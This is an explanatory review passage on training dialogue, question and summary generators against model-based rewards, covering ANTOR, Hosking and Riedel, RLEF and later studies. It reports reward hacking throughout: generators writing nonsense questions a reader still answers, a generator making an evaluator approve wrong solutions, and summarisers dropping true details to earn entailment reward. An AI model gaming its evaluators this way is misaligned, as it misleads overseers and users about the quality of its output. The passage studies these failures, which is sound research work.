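Ohashi and Higashinaka averaged their results over five training runs with different random seeds. F1 rose from 84.0 to 89.8 with MILU and from 83.6 to 90.7 with BERT. ANTOR also beat two established dialogue generators. One of them, SC-GPT, had been trained on many more dialogue datasets and scored 81.1 with MILU and 82.2 with BERT.

Ohashi and Higashinaka report in the same table that BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference, fell from 29.9 to 27.5. They take this to mean that the generator had moved away from the sentences in MultiWOZ to suit the language understanding module. Like chrF, BLEU is an independent but weak check, because it falls whether the new wording is clearer or worse than the clerk's.

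The paper does not report how well the readers did on the clerks' own sentences. The baseline's F1 was about 16 points short of perfect. Some of that gap must have come from sentences that omitted or garbled part of the message, and some from readers that misread good sentences. Fixing the faulty sentences makes the assistant more faithful, but reducing misreadings may only fit its wording to the reader. Without a score for human-written text, there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from each.

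### Taxis and recommendations

The paper gives two example pairs of sentences, both from training with BERT. In one, the system had to ask when and where a taxi should pick the user up. The baseline asked "What time would you like to leave and where are you departing from?" BERT recognised both requests but assigned them to a train. ANTOR asked "Where would you like to be picked up and at what time?", and BERT recognised the taxi. Over all 142 occurrences in the test set, BERT's recognition of the request for a taxi's departure point rose from 14.5% with the baseline to 90.4% with ANTOR.

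The new question is somewhat clearer to people too. It identifies the vehicle, because taxis pick people up and trains don't, and it is a more idiomatic thing to ask a taxi passenger. But a tourist who had just asked for a taxi would have understood the old question. Most of the ambiguity came from the test rather than the wording, because BERT received the sentence without the conversation before it. The extra clarity would help a person only in less usual cases, such as when arranging a train and a taxi at once. Recognition rose by 76 percentage points, and human understanding probably rose by far less.

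The other act was to recommend a restaurant called Charlie Chan, with its price range and postcode. The baseline wrote "charlie chan is a cheap restaurant and the postcode is cb21db". BERT extracted the name, price and postcode correctly but labelled the intent "inform" instead of "recommend". A triple counts only if all its parts match, so this error made all three triples wrong. ANTOR began its sentence with "I recommend charlie chan", and BERT then labelled the intent correctly. Recognition of the price in restaurant recommendations rose from 20.8% to 84.0%, over 49 occurrences, though in this example BERT had also extracted the price correctly from the baseline's sentence.

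A tourist learns the same facts from either sentence, so the change mostly just helps the sentence match the label. The new wording is arguably also more faithful, since the act was a recommendation, but that depends on what the label meant. If the system had simply picked one of several cheap restaurants, "I recommend" would suggest a preference it had no grounds for. The reward can't distinguish this from a justified recommendation, because it depends only on whether the module recovers the label "recommend".

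Neither sentence is gibberish or false, which is to the method's credit. But these examples come from the five types of triple whose recognition improved most, and those types together occur only 241 times in the test set. The five types account for a minor part of the rise in F1, and the paper doesn't illustrate the changes that produced the rest.

### Noise and limited vocabulary

Ohashi and Higashinaka mainly wanted to adapt the generator to difficult conditions. To simulate a noisy room, they converted the MultiWOZ sentences to speech, added background sounds, and ran a speech recogniser on the result. They counted how often the recogniser replaced or dropped each word. During training and testing, a program randomly replaced or dropped the generator's words at the same rates before passing them to the language understanding module.

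To simulate users who know little English, they restricted the vocabulary in the language understanding module's training data. They used word lists from CEFR-J, a Japanese version of the European scale of language proficiency, which has a list for each level from A1 (beginner) upwards. For each level up to B2, they discarded every training sentence that contained a content word outside the list. At A1, this left 11,190 of the 56,750 sentences.

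| Condition | F1 with MILU, baseline → ANTOR | F1 with BERT, baseline → ANTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text, full vocabulary | 84.0 → 89.8 | 83.6 → 90.7 |
| Noise as loud as the speech (0 dB) | 56.0 → 59.4 | 56.2 → 61.5 |
| Mild noise (20 dB) | 63.7 → 67.9 | 63.9 → 69.0 |
| Reader limited to A1 words | 55.0 → 61.1 | 70.8 → 87.0 |
| Reader limited to words up to B2 | 74.8 → 80.1 | 82.5 → 90.6 |

ANTOR improved on the baseline in every condition. Ohashi and Higashinaka conclude that it learned to prefer words that are robust to noise and words that suit the user's level, but their measurements support this only weakly.

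In the noise tests, they also measured the word error rate, the share of the generator's words that the simulated noise corrupted. This rate doesn't depend on the understanding module, so it directly measures whether the generator had learned to use words that are more robust to noise. With BERT it fell from 28.3% to 28.0% in the loudest noise and from 14.1% to 13.7% in the mildest, while F1 rose by about 5 points in both. With MILU the error rate fell a little more, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. These reductions look too small to explain most of the gain in F1. Since F1 rose even more on clean text, where there was no noise to adapt to, much of the improvement may have been the same adjustment to the understanding module. They could have checked this by taking the generator trained on clean text and testing it in the noisy conditions, but they report no such comparison.

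The vocabulary results look similar. With the A1 version of BERT, F1 rose by 16.2 points, but the share of A1 words in the generator's output rose only from 64.8% to 67.0%. With the A1 version of MILU, the share was higher, at 68.1%, but F1 rose by only 6.1 points. So simpler words can't be the main reason for the large gain with BERT.

The A1 reader is also a poor imitation of a beginner. BERT's general training had already included most English words, so filtering the MultiWOZ sentences mainly cut the number of examples for learning the labels to a fifth. With so few examples, the reader probably makes more errors unrelated to hard words, and reinforcement learning can find phrasings that avoid those errors. A real beginner might find the new phrasings no easier than the old ones.

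### The missing comparisons

All of these tests scored the generator with the same language understanding model used to train it. Ohashi and Higashinaka had two such models, MILU and BERT, and could have tested the generator trained with each one on the other. The two models probably share some errors because they learned from the same annotated sentences, but a large drop in score would still have been strong evidence that the generator had adapted to one particular model.

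The experiments also didn't vary β or include a run without the penalty. ANTOR's sentences may have stayed readable because of the penalty, the strong baseline or the short training, and the results cannot separate these explanations.

No one rated the sentences or tried to use them. Ohashi and Higashinaka expect ANTOR to adapt differently when it interacts with humans, because people understand language better than the language understanding modules did and would not have had the same difficulties. They left that test to future work.

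### From recovered acts to completed tasks

A year later, in *Enhancing Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Generative Post-processing Networks*, Ohashi and Higashinaka (2023) tested ANTOR in whole conversations with a simulated user. The user had a goal, such as finding and booking a hotel, and they counted how often the system supplied everything the goal required. The simulated user also relied on BERT to understand the system, so the test was not very independent of ANTOR's training.

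The simulated user recovered dialogue acts more accurately from ANTOR than from the other three initial generators, with an F1 of 81.2, but ANTOR completed only 72.4% of the tasks. Hand-written sentence templates completed 77.3%, despite an F1 of just 71.7. One likely reason is that some triples matter far more than others. For example, a tourist needs a hotel's name to book it but doesn't need to hear "recommend".

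The 2023 paper's main proposal is a second model that rewrites the generator's sentences. This model's reward depends on how much each kind of triple contributes to finishing the task. To estimate the contribution of a hotel's phone number, for example, a program counts the times the user understood the number and the task succeeded, adds the times the user missed it and the task failed, and divides by all occurrences. If those counts are 80 and 40 out of 150, the contribution is 0.8. The rewriting model gains reward in proportion to this figure when the user recovers the triple and loses the same amount when the user doesn't.

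The researchers also trained the rewriting model with plain F1 as the reward, and applied both versions to SC-LSTM, an older and weaker generator. Plain F1 raised the recovery of acts from 60.6 to 76.0 but task completion only from 54.0% to 59.5%. The reward based on contributions raised recovery to 79.1 and completion to 73.0%. Plain F1, which rewards only understanding, therefore produced most of the other reward's gain in recovery but less than a third of its gain in task completion.

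The reward for usefulness also allows omissions. In one conversation, a user asked for a restaurant's address and phone number, and the system mistakenly selected those of a tourist attraction as well. SC-LSTM produced only "Their address is". The rewriting model gave the restaurant's details and omitted the attraction's. Ohashi and Higashinaka suggest that it had determined from the context that the attraction was irrelevant. That is plausible, and the user was better off. But the best-performing version of the reward counted only the triple with the largest contribution in each sentence, so omitting a less important one often did not lower the reward. The same would be true if the user had needed both addresses.

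Ohashi and Higashinaka then tested the rewriting model on crowd workers, who each completed one task, 54 with the original SC-LSTM system and 50 with the rewriting model added. Completion rose from 33% to 52%, almost the same gain as with simulated users, and conversations became shorter. This is the best evidence in the two papers that training against a simulated reader can help real ones, though it is not very strong. The difference in completion was reported as significant at the 5% level, but the test used is meant for paired observations, and each worker used only one system. A standard comparison of two separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.054. The original generator also sometimes failed to finish its sentences, and fixing that would help any listener. The researchers did not run this test on ANTOR, which started from a much better baseline.

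The workers also rated the conversations on a five-point scale. Their average ratings for the system's understanding, the accuracy of its responses and their overall satisfaction were all within 0.06 points of the original system's. Ohashi and Higashinaka take this as a sign that the rewriting model hadn't resorted to unnatural sentences. But ratings alone would have missed the improvement in task completion, and many evaluations rely on them. *Rewarding What Matters* (2024), for example, describes a dialogue generator whose reward depends on supplying what the user asked for, not on whether a reader recovers a dialogue act. Six people rated its responses in 50 dialogue turns, and it beat two earlier systems on appropriateness and matched the better of them on fluency. Such ratings can reveal awkward or irrelevant sentences, but the evaluators did not have to use the information to find a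 restaurant.

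## A question writer rewarded when a question answering model finds the answer

Ohashi and Higashinaka had no human ratings of ANTOR's sentences. Three years earlier, Hosking and Riedel had collected human ratings for a system that writes questions. They rewarded the system when a question answering model found the answer. The model's score rose during training, but the human ratings fell.

### Passages, answers and rewards

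The generator receives a passage and the location of an answer in it, and writes a question to match. Given "this paper investigates rewards for question generation" and the answer "question generation", it might write "what is investigated in the paper?" The training examples came from SQuAD, roughly 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. SQuAD has only one question for each answer, so supervised training gives the generator one way of asking when there may be dozens. Hosking and Riedel hoped that a reward would let it learn others.

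They first trained the generator on the human-written questions, then tried three kinds of reward, separately and in combination. For the understanding-based reward, a model called QANet read the passage and the question and marked the words it predicted to be the answer. The reward was the F1 score between those words and the true answer. If the answer is "john wesley and charles wesley" and QANet marks only "charles wesley", precision is 1, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57.

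The fluency reward favored questions with low perplexity under a separate language model, meaning that the model predicted their words well. The last reward came from a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a person wrote the question. In some runs the discriminator kept training alongside the generator, which made the training adversarial. Hosking and Riedel also kept the supervised loss on human-written questions throughout, but they used no KL penalty.

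### Pointing at the answer

| Reward | Change in question answering F1 | Change in perplexity | Human fluency (1–5) | Human relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised baseline) | – | – | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Language model only | −3.7 | −13.4 | not rated | not rated |
| Question answering only | +3.9 | +226 | not rated | not rated |
| Both | +2.0 | −16.3 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Both, plus adversarial discriminator | +1.3 | −6.2 | 2.89 | 2.82 |

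When Hosking and Riedel rewarded only the question answering score, it rose by 3.9 points and perplexity got worse by 226. This model produced "who in anglicans ?" from a passage that traces Methodist beliefs to the church's founders, "especially john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)". The answer is the two names. A crowd worker had asked "who were two of the founders of the united methodist church?"

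QANet only has to mark a stretch of the passage. "Who" indicates that the answer is a person, and "anglicans" is the word right after the two names, so the model probably only had to look for names nearby. The generator knew where the answer was and could copy words from the passage, which made it easy to learn to write questions like this. A person with the passage in front of them might guess the right answer, but nobody could use the question in a reading test.

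The generator failed in a different way when the language model reward was its only reward. It repeated "according to the writings of the church 's founders" in a loop, since each repetition is easy to predict. With both rewards, it wrote "who are the writings of the church 's founders?", which has the form of a question but makes no sense.

Three workers rated 300 questions for fluency and relevance to the passage and answer. They rated the model trained on both rewards significantly worse than the baseline, even though it had improved on both automatic scores. They did not rate the model that produced "who in anglicans ?", so that extreme case doesn't explain the lower ratings. They gave the human-written questions 4.67 for fluency and 4.72 for relevance, so the baseline had plenty of room to improve.

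### Why the correlation did not help

The question answering score has a correlation of 0.439 with human relevance ratings, so a straight-line fit to the score would account for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings (0.439² ≈ 0.19). The correlation also implies very little benefit from the training. If the relevance ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the F1 scores one of 40 (plausible values, though the paper doesn't give them), a rise of 2 points in F1 would go with a rise of about 0.03 in relevance, but relevance actually fell by 0.37.

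Most of the correlation came from the bottom of the scale. Suppose that F1 averages 0.1 for questions with the lowest rating and about 0.7 for all the others. The correlation is then positive, and the reward helps turn a terrible question into a middling one. After that, improving the question doesn't raise the reward on average, so the remaining gains come from suiting QANet, for example with a trick that makes it mark exactly the right words and raises F1 from 0.7 to 1.

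### The supervised loss and the fluency reward

The supervised loss kept human-written questions probable. After training on both rewards, the generator gave the human-written test questions slightly more probability than before, with a negative log-likelihood 0.5 lower. But this loss depends only on the probability of human-written questions, whereas the system chose its output with beam search, which looks for the most probable question it can find. A bad phrasing can therefore become the top choice even if the generator still gives the human phrasing a reasonable probability.

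A KL penalty would have directly reduced the reward for "who in anglicans ?", but Hosking and Riedel's experiment can't show whether that would have been enough to prevent such questions.

The fluency reward, which came from a language model, prevented the worst effects of the question answering reward. Perplexity improved by 16.3 with both rewards, more than with the fluency reward alone, and Hosking and Riedel suggest that the question answering reward acted as a form of regularisation. Human ratings of fluency still fell. Perplexity had a correlation of only 0.355 with those ratings, and a familiar string of words can have low perplexity without meaning anything. Adding the fluency reward ruled out some nonsense, but the generator could still write nonsense that scored well on both rewards.

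### Filtering instead of training

Hosking and Riedel proposed using the scores to rerank or filter a large number of questions from the baseline, instead of training on them. They hoped to keep the useful information in the scores "without allowing the model to exploit them". Filtering out the lowest-scoring questions suits their data, because that is the range where the scores agreed best with people's judgments. Choosing only the highest-scoring question would be riskier, because the question answering model may have scored it highly by mistake.

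They left this for future work. Wei, Stamper and Carvalho later built such a filter for multiple-choice questions in *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025). Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, wrote a large pool of questions (for example, 200) for each learning objective. The program then shuffled the options, added "none of the above", and kept questions for which Phi-2 put most of its probability on one option. Of these, it kept only the ones that Phi-2 matched to the intended learning objective.

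Seven experts answered 64 of the resulting questions, and most agreed that the questions had clear answers and generally fitted their objectives. However, the experts judged the output of the whole pipeline, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of the filter. Phi-2 also wrote the questions that it checked, so its factual errors could easily pass the check.

### Two attempts at a better reward

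Scialom and Staiano (2019), in *Ask to Learn*, responded to Hosking and Riedel's result by changing the reward. They wanted questions that a curious person might ask after reading a sentence, so the answer should be in the surrounding paragraph but not in the sentence itself. Their reward was the question answering model's confidence given the paragraph, minus its confidence given only the sentence. A phrasing that makes the model confident regardless of the text raises both terms, so it doesn't increase the reward.

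The training also included the supervised loss. Three English speakers rated 50 samples on five-point scales, and the average relevance rating rose from 2.54 to 2.65 while the average for making sense fell from 3.21 to 3.09. Ratings for a second pair of models, which had extra supervised training first, changed in the same directions by similar amounts. With so few samples, these changes could be due to chance. The reward-trained model also repeated some of the baseline's mistakes. Given a sentence about Super Bowl festivities in San Francisco, the baseline asked how many people live in San Diego, and the reward-trained model asked about San Diego's average rainfall.

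Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, got a clearer improvement from one reward and a clear failure from another. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require a reader to combine several facts. The generator received only the text and selected what to ask. They also kept the supervised loss and tried three rewards. The fluency reward was again based on a language model's perplexity. The relevance reward used a classifier trained to distinguish human-written questions from corrupted ones, and the answerability reward used SpanBERT, a question answering model.

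There was no intended answer to check against, so the answerability reward was based on SpanBERT's confidence in whatever answer it found:

reward = −log(1 − c + ε)

Here c is the geometric mean of the probabilities SpanBERT assigns to the start and end of its answer, and ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The reward is about 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds as much reward as going from 0 to 0.9, so the formula strongly favors extreme confidence, whether or not it is justified.

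Workers rated questions on 200 documents without knowing which model had written them.

| Reward | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerable (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised baseline) | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 |

The answerability reward made questions much less answerable. The share of questions beginning or ending with "what year" or a similar phrase rose from 11.2% to 45.0%. Xie and colleagues suggest that SpanBERT had learned a shortcut from HotpotQA, where many questions ask for dates. One question with a high reward asked in what year "The Worst Journey" was born. A sensible question about which organisation published a magazine got a low reward, apparently because it required SpanBERT to connect two facts.

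The relevance reward did better on every rating. Its gain in answerability is small enough to be chance, but the fall in unreadable questions, from 11.8% to 4.4%, probably isn't. The likely reason is how the classifier was trained. Xie and colleagues made its bad examples by taking questions from other documents, or by replacing a name with one that was missing from the text or belonged elsewhere in it. Earlier generators often produced questions about things the text never mentions, so the classifier had been trained to reject the kind of mistake that the generator made. SpanBERT had been trained to find answers, which does little to help it recognise that a question has none.

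Training with all three rewards combined produced questions that were less answerable and slightly less relevant than the baseline's, even though one of the rewards was for relevance. BLEU did not reflect this decline, since it rose under every reward. Xie and colleagues attribute much of the rise to length. The baseline's questions were 44% longer than the human ones, and reward training shortened them.

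### Testing a reward before training

Xie and colleagues found that the relevance reward agreed best with human ratings, while SpanBERT's median score was low for both answerable and unanswerable questions. They recommend checking a reward's correlation with human judgement before training on it, a check that would have ruled out their answerability reward. But four of the five models whose questions they rated had already been trained on rewards, so their correlations partly reflect how well each reward still matched human judgement after such training. Checking only the baseline's questions would be less informative.

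Current models do much better on ordinary questions. *RAGalyst* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.752 between Gemini 2.5 Pro's answerability scores and human labels on 500 questions from SQuAD 2.0. People wrote those questions, and none had been optimised to get a high score from Gemini. *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 mini in place of human raters and relies on similar evidence. It cites agreement above 80% between people and model judges, but that figure comes from a general benchmark, not from questions written by its own trained generator.

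*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows that such agreement can break down over a long training run. The generator solved reasoning problems, and its reward depended on how an evaluator model answered questions about each solution. Accuracy rose strongly at first, so the reward must have been tracking something related to correctness. When the researchers kept training long after accuracy levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The generator had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions.

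Giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Hosking and Riedel's reward compared QANet's answer with the true answer every time, but it still failed because nothing checked the question itself.

### Question writers since 2025

Some exploits stop working when a stronger model reads the output. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a generator trained against a small judge model learned to write overlong replies, repeat recent turns and put several alternative replies in parentheses. All three worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which was not used in training.

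A weak reader can also fail to reward good questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions, with a reward that depends on a simulated user's reply. The model recognised 85.6% of ambiguous requests as needing clarification with a 7-billion-parameter simulator, but only 46.2% with a 3-billion-parameter one. In a manual check of eight cases, the smaller simulator gave a reply consistent with the user's intention only once, so even a well-chosen question would usually have received little reward.

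Some recent systems reward a question for its difficulty or quality, not only for being answerable. *Ask-E* (2026) gives the full reward when exactly one of two solver models is right, because a question that both can answer is too easy. However, one solver might also fail because the question is ambiguous. *CasePlay* (2026), which generates medical questions, combines a reward based on answer accuracy with one for quality, because accuracy mostly reflects difficulty. The same model answers the questions and judges their quality, so its weaknesses may affect both rewards.

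Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Intrinsic Duality for Multi-Hop Question Generation*, use the link between questions and answers without rewarding sampled text. They train one model to both write and answer questions, with extra supervised losses that bring its internal representations of matching questions and answers closer together. They report better results in automatic and human evaluations. Their method doesn't search for text that scores well with a question answering model, so it avoids the pressure that produced "who in anglicans ?"

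*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards the generator for predicted human ratings instead of the reader's success. The generator writes questions that a peer reviewer might ask about a research paper. Experts marked 572 questions as good or bad on effort, use of evidence and grounding in the paper, and the researchers trained a reward model on these marks. The reward model predicted the marks with 72% accuracy, against 53% for GPT-5. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because most marks for model-written questions were "bad". If the human reviewers and the three models in the study had supplied equal numbers of questions, always predicting "bad" would have been right about 75% of the time.

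In a blind evaluation on more than 100 papers, four experts nevertheless scored the trained generator close to what the reward model had given it. On a scale from 0 to 3, the experts gave it 0.66, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.57 for human reviewers. The reward model had given the generator 0.55, Gemini 0.51 and o3 0.72, which is the same order. If the generator had been exploiting the reward model, its score from that model should have been inflated relative to the other two, but all three were about 0.1 below the experts' scores.

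The effect of the training is harder to judge because Sharma and colleagues do not report expert ratings for the model they started from. The score the reward model gave the generator rose from 0.28 to 0.55. The most similar model that the experts rated, an older Qwen model of the same size, scored 0.05, but some of the difference between it and the trained generator must come from starting with a newer model.

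## A summariser rewarded when an entailment model finds its claims supported

Hosking and Riedel's question answering model could find the right answer to a nonsensical question, and the reward did not check the question itself. A summary is easier to check, because everything in it should follow from a document that the reader can also see. Roit and colleagues rewarded a summariser when an entailment model judged that a news article supported its summary. After this training, human raters found twice as many of its summaries fully supported, which makes this the clearest success so far. But the summaries also became shorter, partly because the summariser could avoid getting a detail wrong by leaving it out.

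### From entailment to a reward

One text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis) if a person who accepted the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. "Two people have been arrested in Leeds" entails "Two people have been arrested" but not "Two men have been arrested", though that could well be true. A summary can therefore fail the entailment test without contradicting the article.

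Roit and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from entailment feedback, or RLEF. Their reader was the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, trained on public examples of entailment. It takes the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and outputs "1" if the article entails the summary and "0" if it doesn't. If p is the probability of "1", the summariser receives a reward of log p at the last token. The reward is 0 at p = 1, −0.05 at p = 0.95 and −1.6 at p = 0.2, so most of the gain comes from raising low probabilities. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.1, whereas under Xie and colleagues' answerability reward the same step added as much as going from 0 to 0.9.

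The full reward for a summary mixes this with the KL penalty:

(1 − α) log p − α log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π is the summariser and ρ is the supervised baseline. Dividing by 1 − α gives a β of about 0.11 when α = 0.1 and a β of 0.25 when α = 0.2. The method defines the penalty token by token, but Roit and colleagues found training more stable when they summed the token penalties and applied the total to the whole summary.

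Because the reward is a logarithm, the theoretical optimum raises p to the power 1/β. This exponent is 9 for the lighter penalty and 4 for the heavier one. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to write two summaries, one with p = 0.99 and one with p = 0.5. At the optimum, the first is about 470 times as probable as the second under the lighter penalty, but only about 15 times under the heavier one.

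### Results on BBC news

The main experiments used XSum, a set of about 200,000 BBC news articles in which the first sentence of each article serves as the summary and the rest as the document. The first sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model trained on these pairs learns to add facts that it can't get from the document.

Roit and colleagues compared the supervised baseline with two trained versions of the same 11-billion-parameter summariser. The two versions differed in both penalty weight and sampling temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable words. The version with the lighter penalty used a temperature of 1, and the one with the heavier penalty used 0.3.

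| | Supervised baseline | Lighter penalty (α = 0.1) | Heavier penalty (α = 0.2) | Human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the reader | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% | – |
| Q² | 41.1 | 54.8 | 48.4 | – |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 41.8 | 44.8 | – |
| Average length (tokens) | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 | – |
| Raters: supported by the article | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% | 23.6% |
| Raters: captures the main idea | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% | 62.6% |
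| Raters: concise | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% | 30.3% |

The first row is the weakest evidence because the same entailment model supplied the reward. Q² is a separate metric that generates questions from the summary, answers them from the article and compares those answers with the summary's. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the human-written one. For the last three rows, three people judged each system's summaries of 100 articles and were told to answer "no" for even a slight deviation.

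Under the lighter penalty, the reader's acceptance rate rose by 31 percentage points and the raters' by 29. The raters were much stricter throughout, but the gap hardly changed, from 37 points before training to 38 after. If the summariser had mostly learned to exploit the reader, the gap should have widened. The summariser also didn't become a copier like the one Ziegler and colleagues produced. A measure close to the average length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98.

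The published margins of error for the ratings, about 5 points either way, are calculated as if 300 judgements of 100 summaries were independent. A margin based on 100 summaries would be closer to 10 points. Even with that wider margin, the rise in supported summaries is too large to be explained by sampling error, but sampling error might explain the difference between the two penalties in capturing the main idea (78.0% against 70.6%).

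Reinforcement learning also made far better use of the entailment model than filtering the training data did. When Roit and colleagues trained a summariser only on the human-written summaries that the entailment model accepted, raters found 31.3% of its output supported, barely more than the baseline's 27.3%.

### Staying close to a faulty baseline

The lighter penalty gave the worst ROUGE score but the best human ratings, so its summaries were better despite the low score. ANTOR's BLEU score also fell during training, but without human ratings nobody could tell whether the new wording was better or worse. Only 23.6% of the human-written summaries were supported by their articles, so a summariser that became less like them could easily become more faithful.

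The KL penalty kept the summariser close to a baseline that had learned from those summaries, and nearly three-quarters of the baseline's own summaries contained something unsupported. The penalty therefore preserved both the baseline's grammar and its tendency to add facts. Raters could understand 98.7% of the summaries written under the lighter penalty and 99.0% of the baseline's, so the heavier penalty could preserve almost no additional fluency.

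A second dataset fits this explanation. On summaries of Reddit posts, the reader already accepted 94.1% of the baseline's output. Training with the lighter penalty raised this to 99.4% and Q² from 74.3 to 77.6, while ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.2 points, compared with 3.6 on the news articles. Where the baseline was mostly faithful already, becoming more faithful did not require moving far from it. (The summariser also had less to gain there, which would have kept it close in any case.)

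The temperature changed along with α, so the comparison between the two penalties doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Roit and colleagues did vary the two separately, and found that a smaller α and a higher temperature each went with higher entailment and lower ROUGE. But those tests used only automatic metrics, so we can't tell how much of the difference in human ratings came from the penalty. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, so the best-rated summariser had the weakest penalty they tested. A weaker one might have done better, or might have produced the kind of collapse they saw in a smaller model.

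### Leaving things out

An entailment reward favours omission even if the entailment model never makes a mistake. An article that entails "two people were arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" also entails "two people were arrested". Removing a claim never makes a supported summary unsupported, and it can make an unsupported summary supported if that claim was the only problem. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A summary with five claims is then fully supported 77% of the time, and one with three claims 86% of the time. The summary "Something happened" would earn nearly the full reward for any news article. Only the KL penalty discourages such a summary, which the baseline would almost never write.

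To look for omissions directly, Roit and colleagues saved summaries of 200 articles at intervals while training the summariser with the heavier penalty. They then examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's label changed from one version of a summary to the next, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of the 60, the new version had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". The summariser changed the main claim in 16 cases and swapped one participant or detail for another in 8. Some summaries fell into more than one category.

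An early version of one summary said two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a three-year-old boy died at a water park. A later version left out the manslaughter and gave the boy's age as four, and the entailment model judged it supported. If the article never mentioned manslaughter, the omission made the summary more faithful, but if it did, people reading the summary missed an important fact. Roit and colleagues did not count how many of the dropped details were true. These cases come from the summariser with the heavier penalty, whose summaries were on average only 1.6 tokens shorter than the baseline's. The summariser with the lighter penalty probably dropped more, since its summaries were 4 tokens shorter.

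The human ratings could not have revealed this loss. The raters judged whether each summary was understandable, supported, concise and true to the article's main idea. A summary that leaves out a true but secondary fact can get a "yes" on all four questions, and the omission may even help it pass as concise. The ratings are good evidence that the summariser invented less, but little evidence of how much true detail it kept.

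### When the summariser is small

Omission became much worse in the smallest model. Roit and colleagues trained T5 models of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters with the same settings. Entailment rose well above the baseline for all three. The two larger models changed the length of their summaries only slightly, but after training the smallest wrote summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

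They suggest two reasons. A larger summariser may be better at earning the reward while keeping the penalty low, and its baseline, which is the same size, may be better at giving low probability to uninformative summaries. The second reason matters more for the penalty in general, because if a small baseline gives an uninformative summary a fairly high probability, the penalty for writing it is small at any given α.

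Another version of the 220-million-parameter model avoided the collapse. The researchers lowered its temperature because training had been unstable, and its average summary length fell only from 20.5 to 17.7 tokens. Raters found 38.3% of a small trained model's summaries supported, about the same as for the 11-billion-parameter model with the heavier penalty.

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had similar trouble when they used factuality scores directly as rewards. The summariser often lost abilities it had started with unless both it and the model behind the score were large. They switched to a more constrained method, in which the summariser wrote two very similar summaries of each document and two automatic metrics scored them. The researchers kept a pair only if both metrics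 scored the same summary higher, which discarded between 27% and 37% of the pairs. They then used direct preference optimization to make the higher-scoring summaries more probable.

With this method, a model of 406 million parameters improved from 61.9 to 86.6 on AlignScore, a third factuality metric, and never collapsed. The similarity between the pairs probably helped, because a summariser can't learn to halve the length of its summaries from pairs that differ by a few words. It also learned from a fixed set of its own earlier summaries, so it couldn't search for new text that would score well without being accurate. Requiring two metrics also helped. For a 6-billion-parameter model, using one metric lowered AlignScore from 59.7 to 54.1 in one setting, while using both raised it to 71.7.

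AlignScore is a less independent check than it appears, because it and one of the two training metrics are both based on entailment. Ye and colleagues had no human ratings, but they asked GPT-4o mini to compare the overall quality of summaries from the trained and original models. It preferred the trained model's summaries 51.4% of the time in one of eight comparisons, and between 39.0% and 47.2% of the time in the other seven. When they asked for its reasons, they found that the summaries it preferred contained more detail. They call much of that detail unnecessary and say that dropping it reduces the risk of errors.

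### Errors that the reader accepts

Training on the entailment model's judgements removes only the errors that the model can detect. In the human evaluation of RLEF, 39 of the 100 summaries written under the lighter penalty were each rejected by most raters. Roit and colleagues examined the phrases that the raters had objected to. Twenty-eight were small inventions, mainly names, numbers, places and job titles that weren't in the article, and the entailment model had accepted most of these. Five were larger inventions and five were contradictions.

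One article mentioned a man called Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. He did hold an ambassador's post, so Roit and colleagues suspect that the entailment model relied on something it had learned in training instead of on the article. That would be a serious fault, because the model would be most likely to accept inventions that sound plausible, which people are also least likely to question.

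By the end of training, the entailment model accepted about 95% of the summaries, including most of the bad ones. Its outputs had become nearly useless for telling good summaries from bad ones, so further training against it could have done little to improve faithfulness. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct errors the entailment model doesn't detect.

### Longer answers and stronger readers

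Since 2025, most work on factuality rewards has moved from one-sentence summaries to answers of several paragraphs. Much larger language models now check these answers claim by claim, but omission is still a problem.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model a reward of 1 if every claim in its answer was supported and 0 otherwise. They also removed the KL penalty. This reward strongly favours shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 14 claims earns the reward 49% of the time and one with 5 claims 77%.

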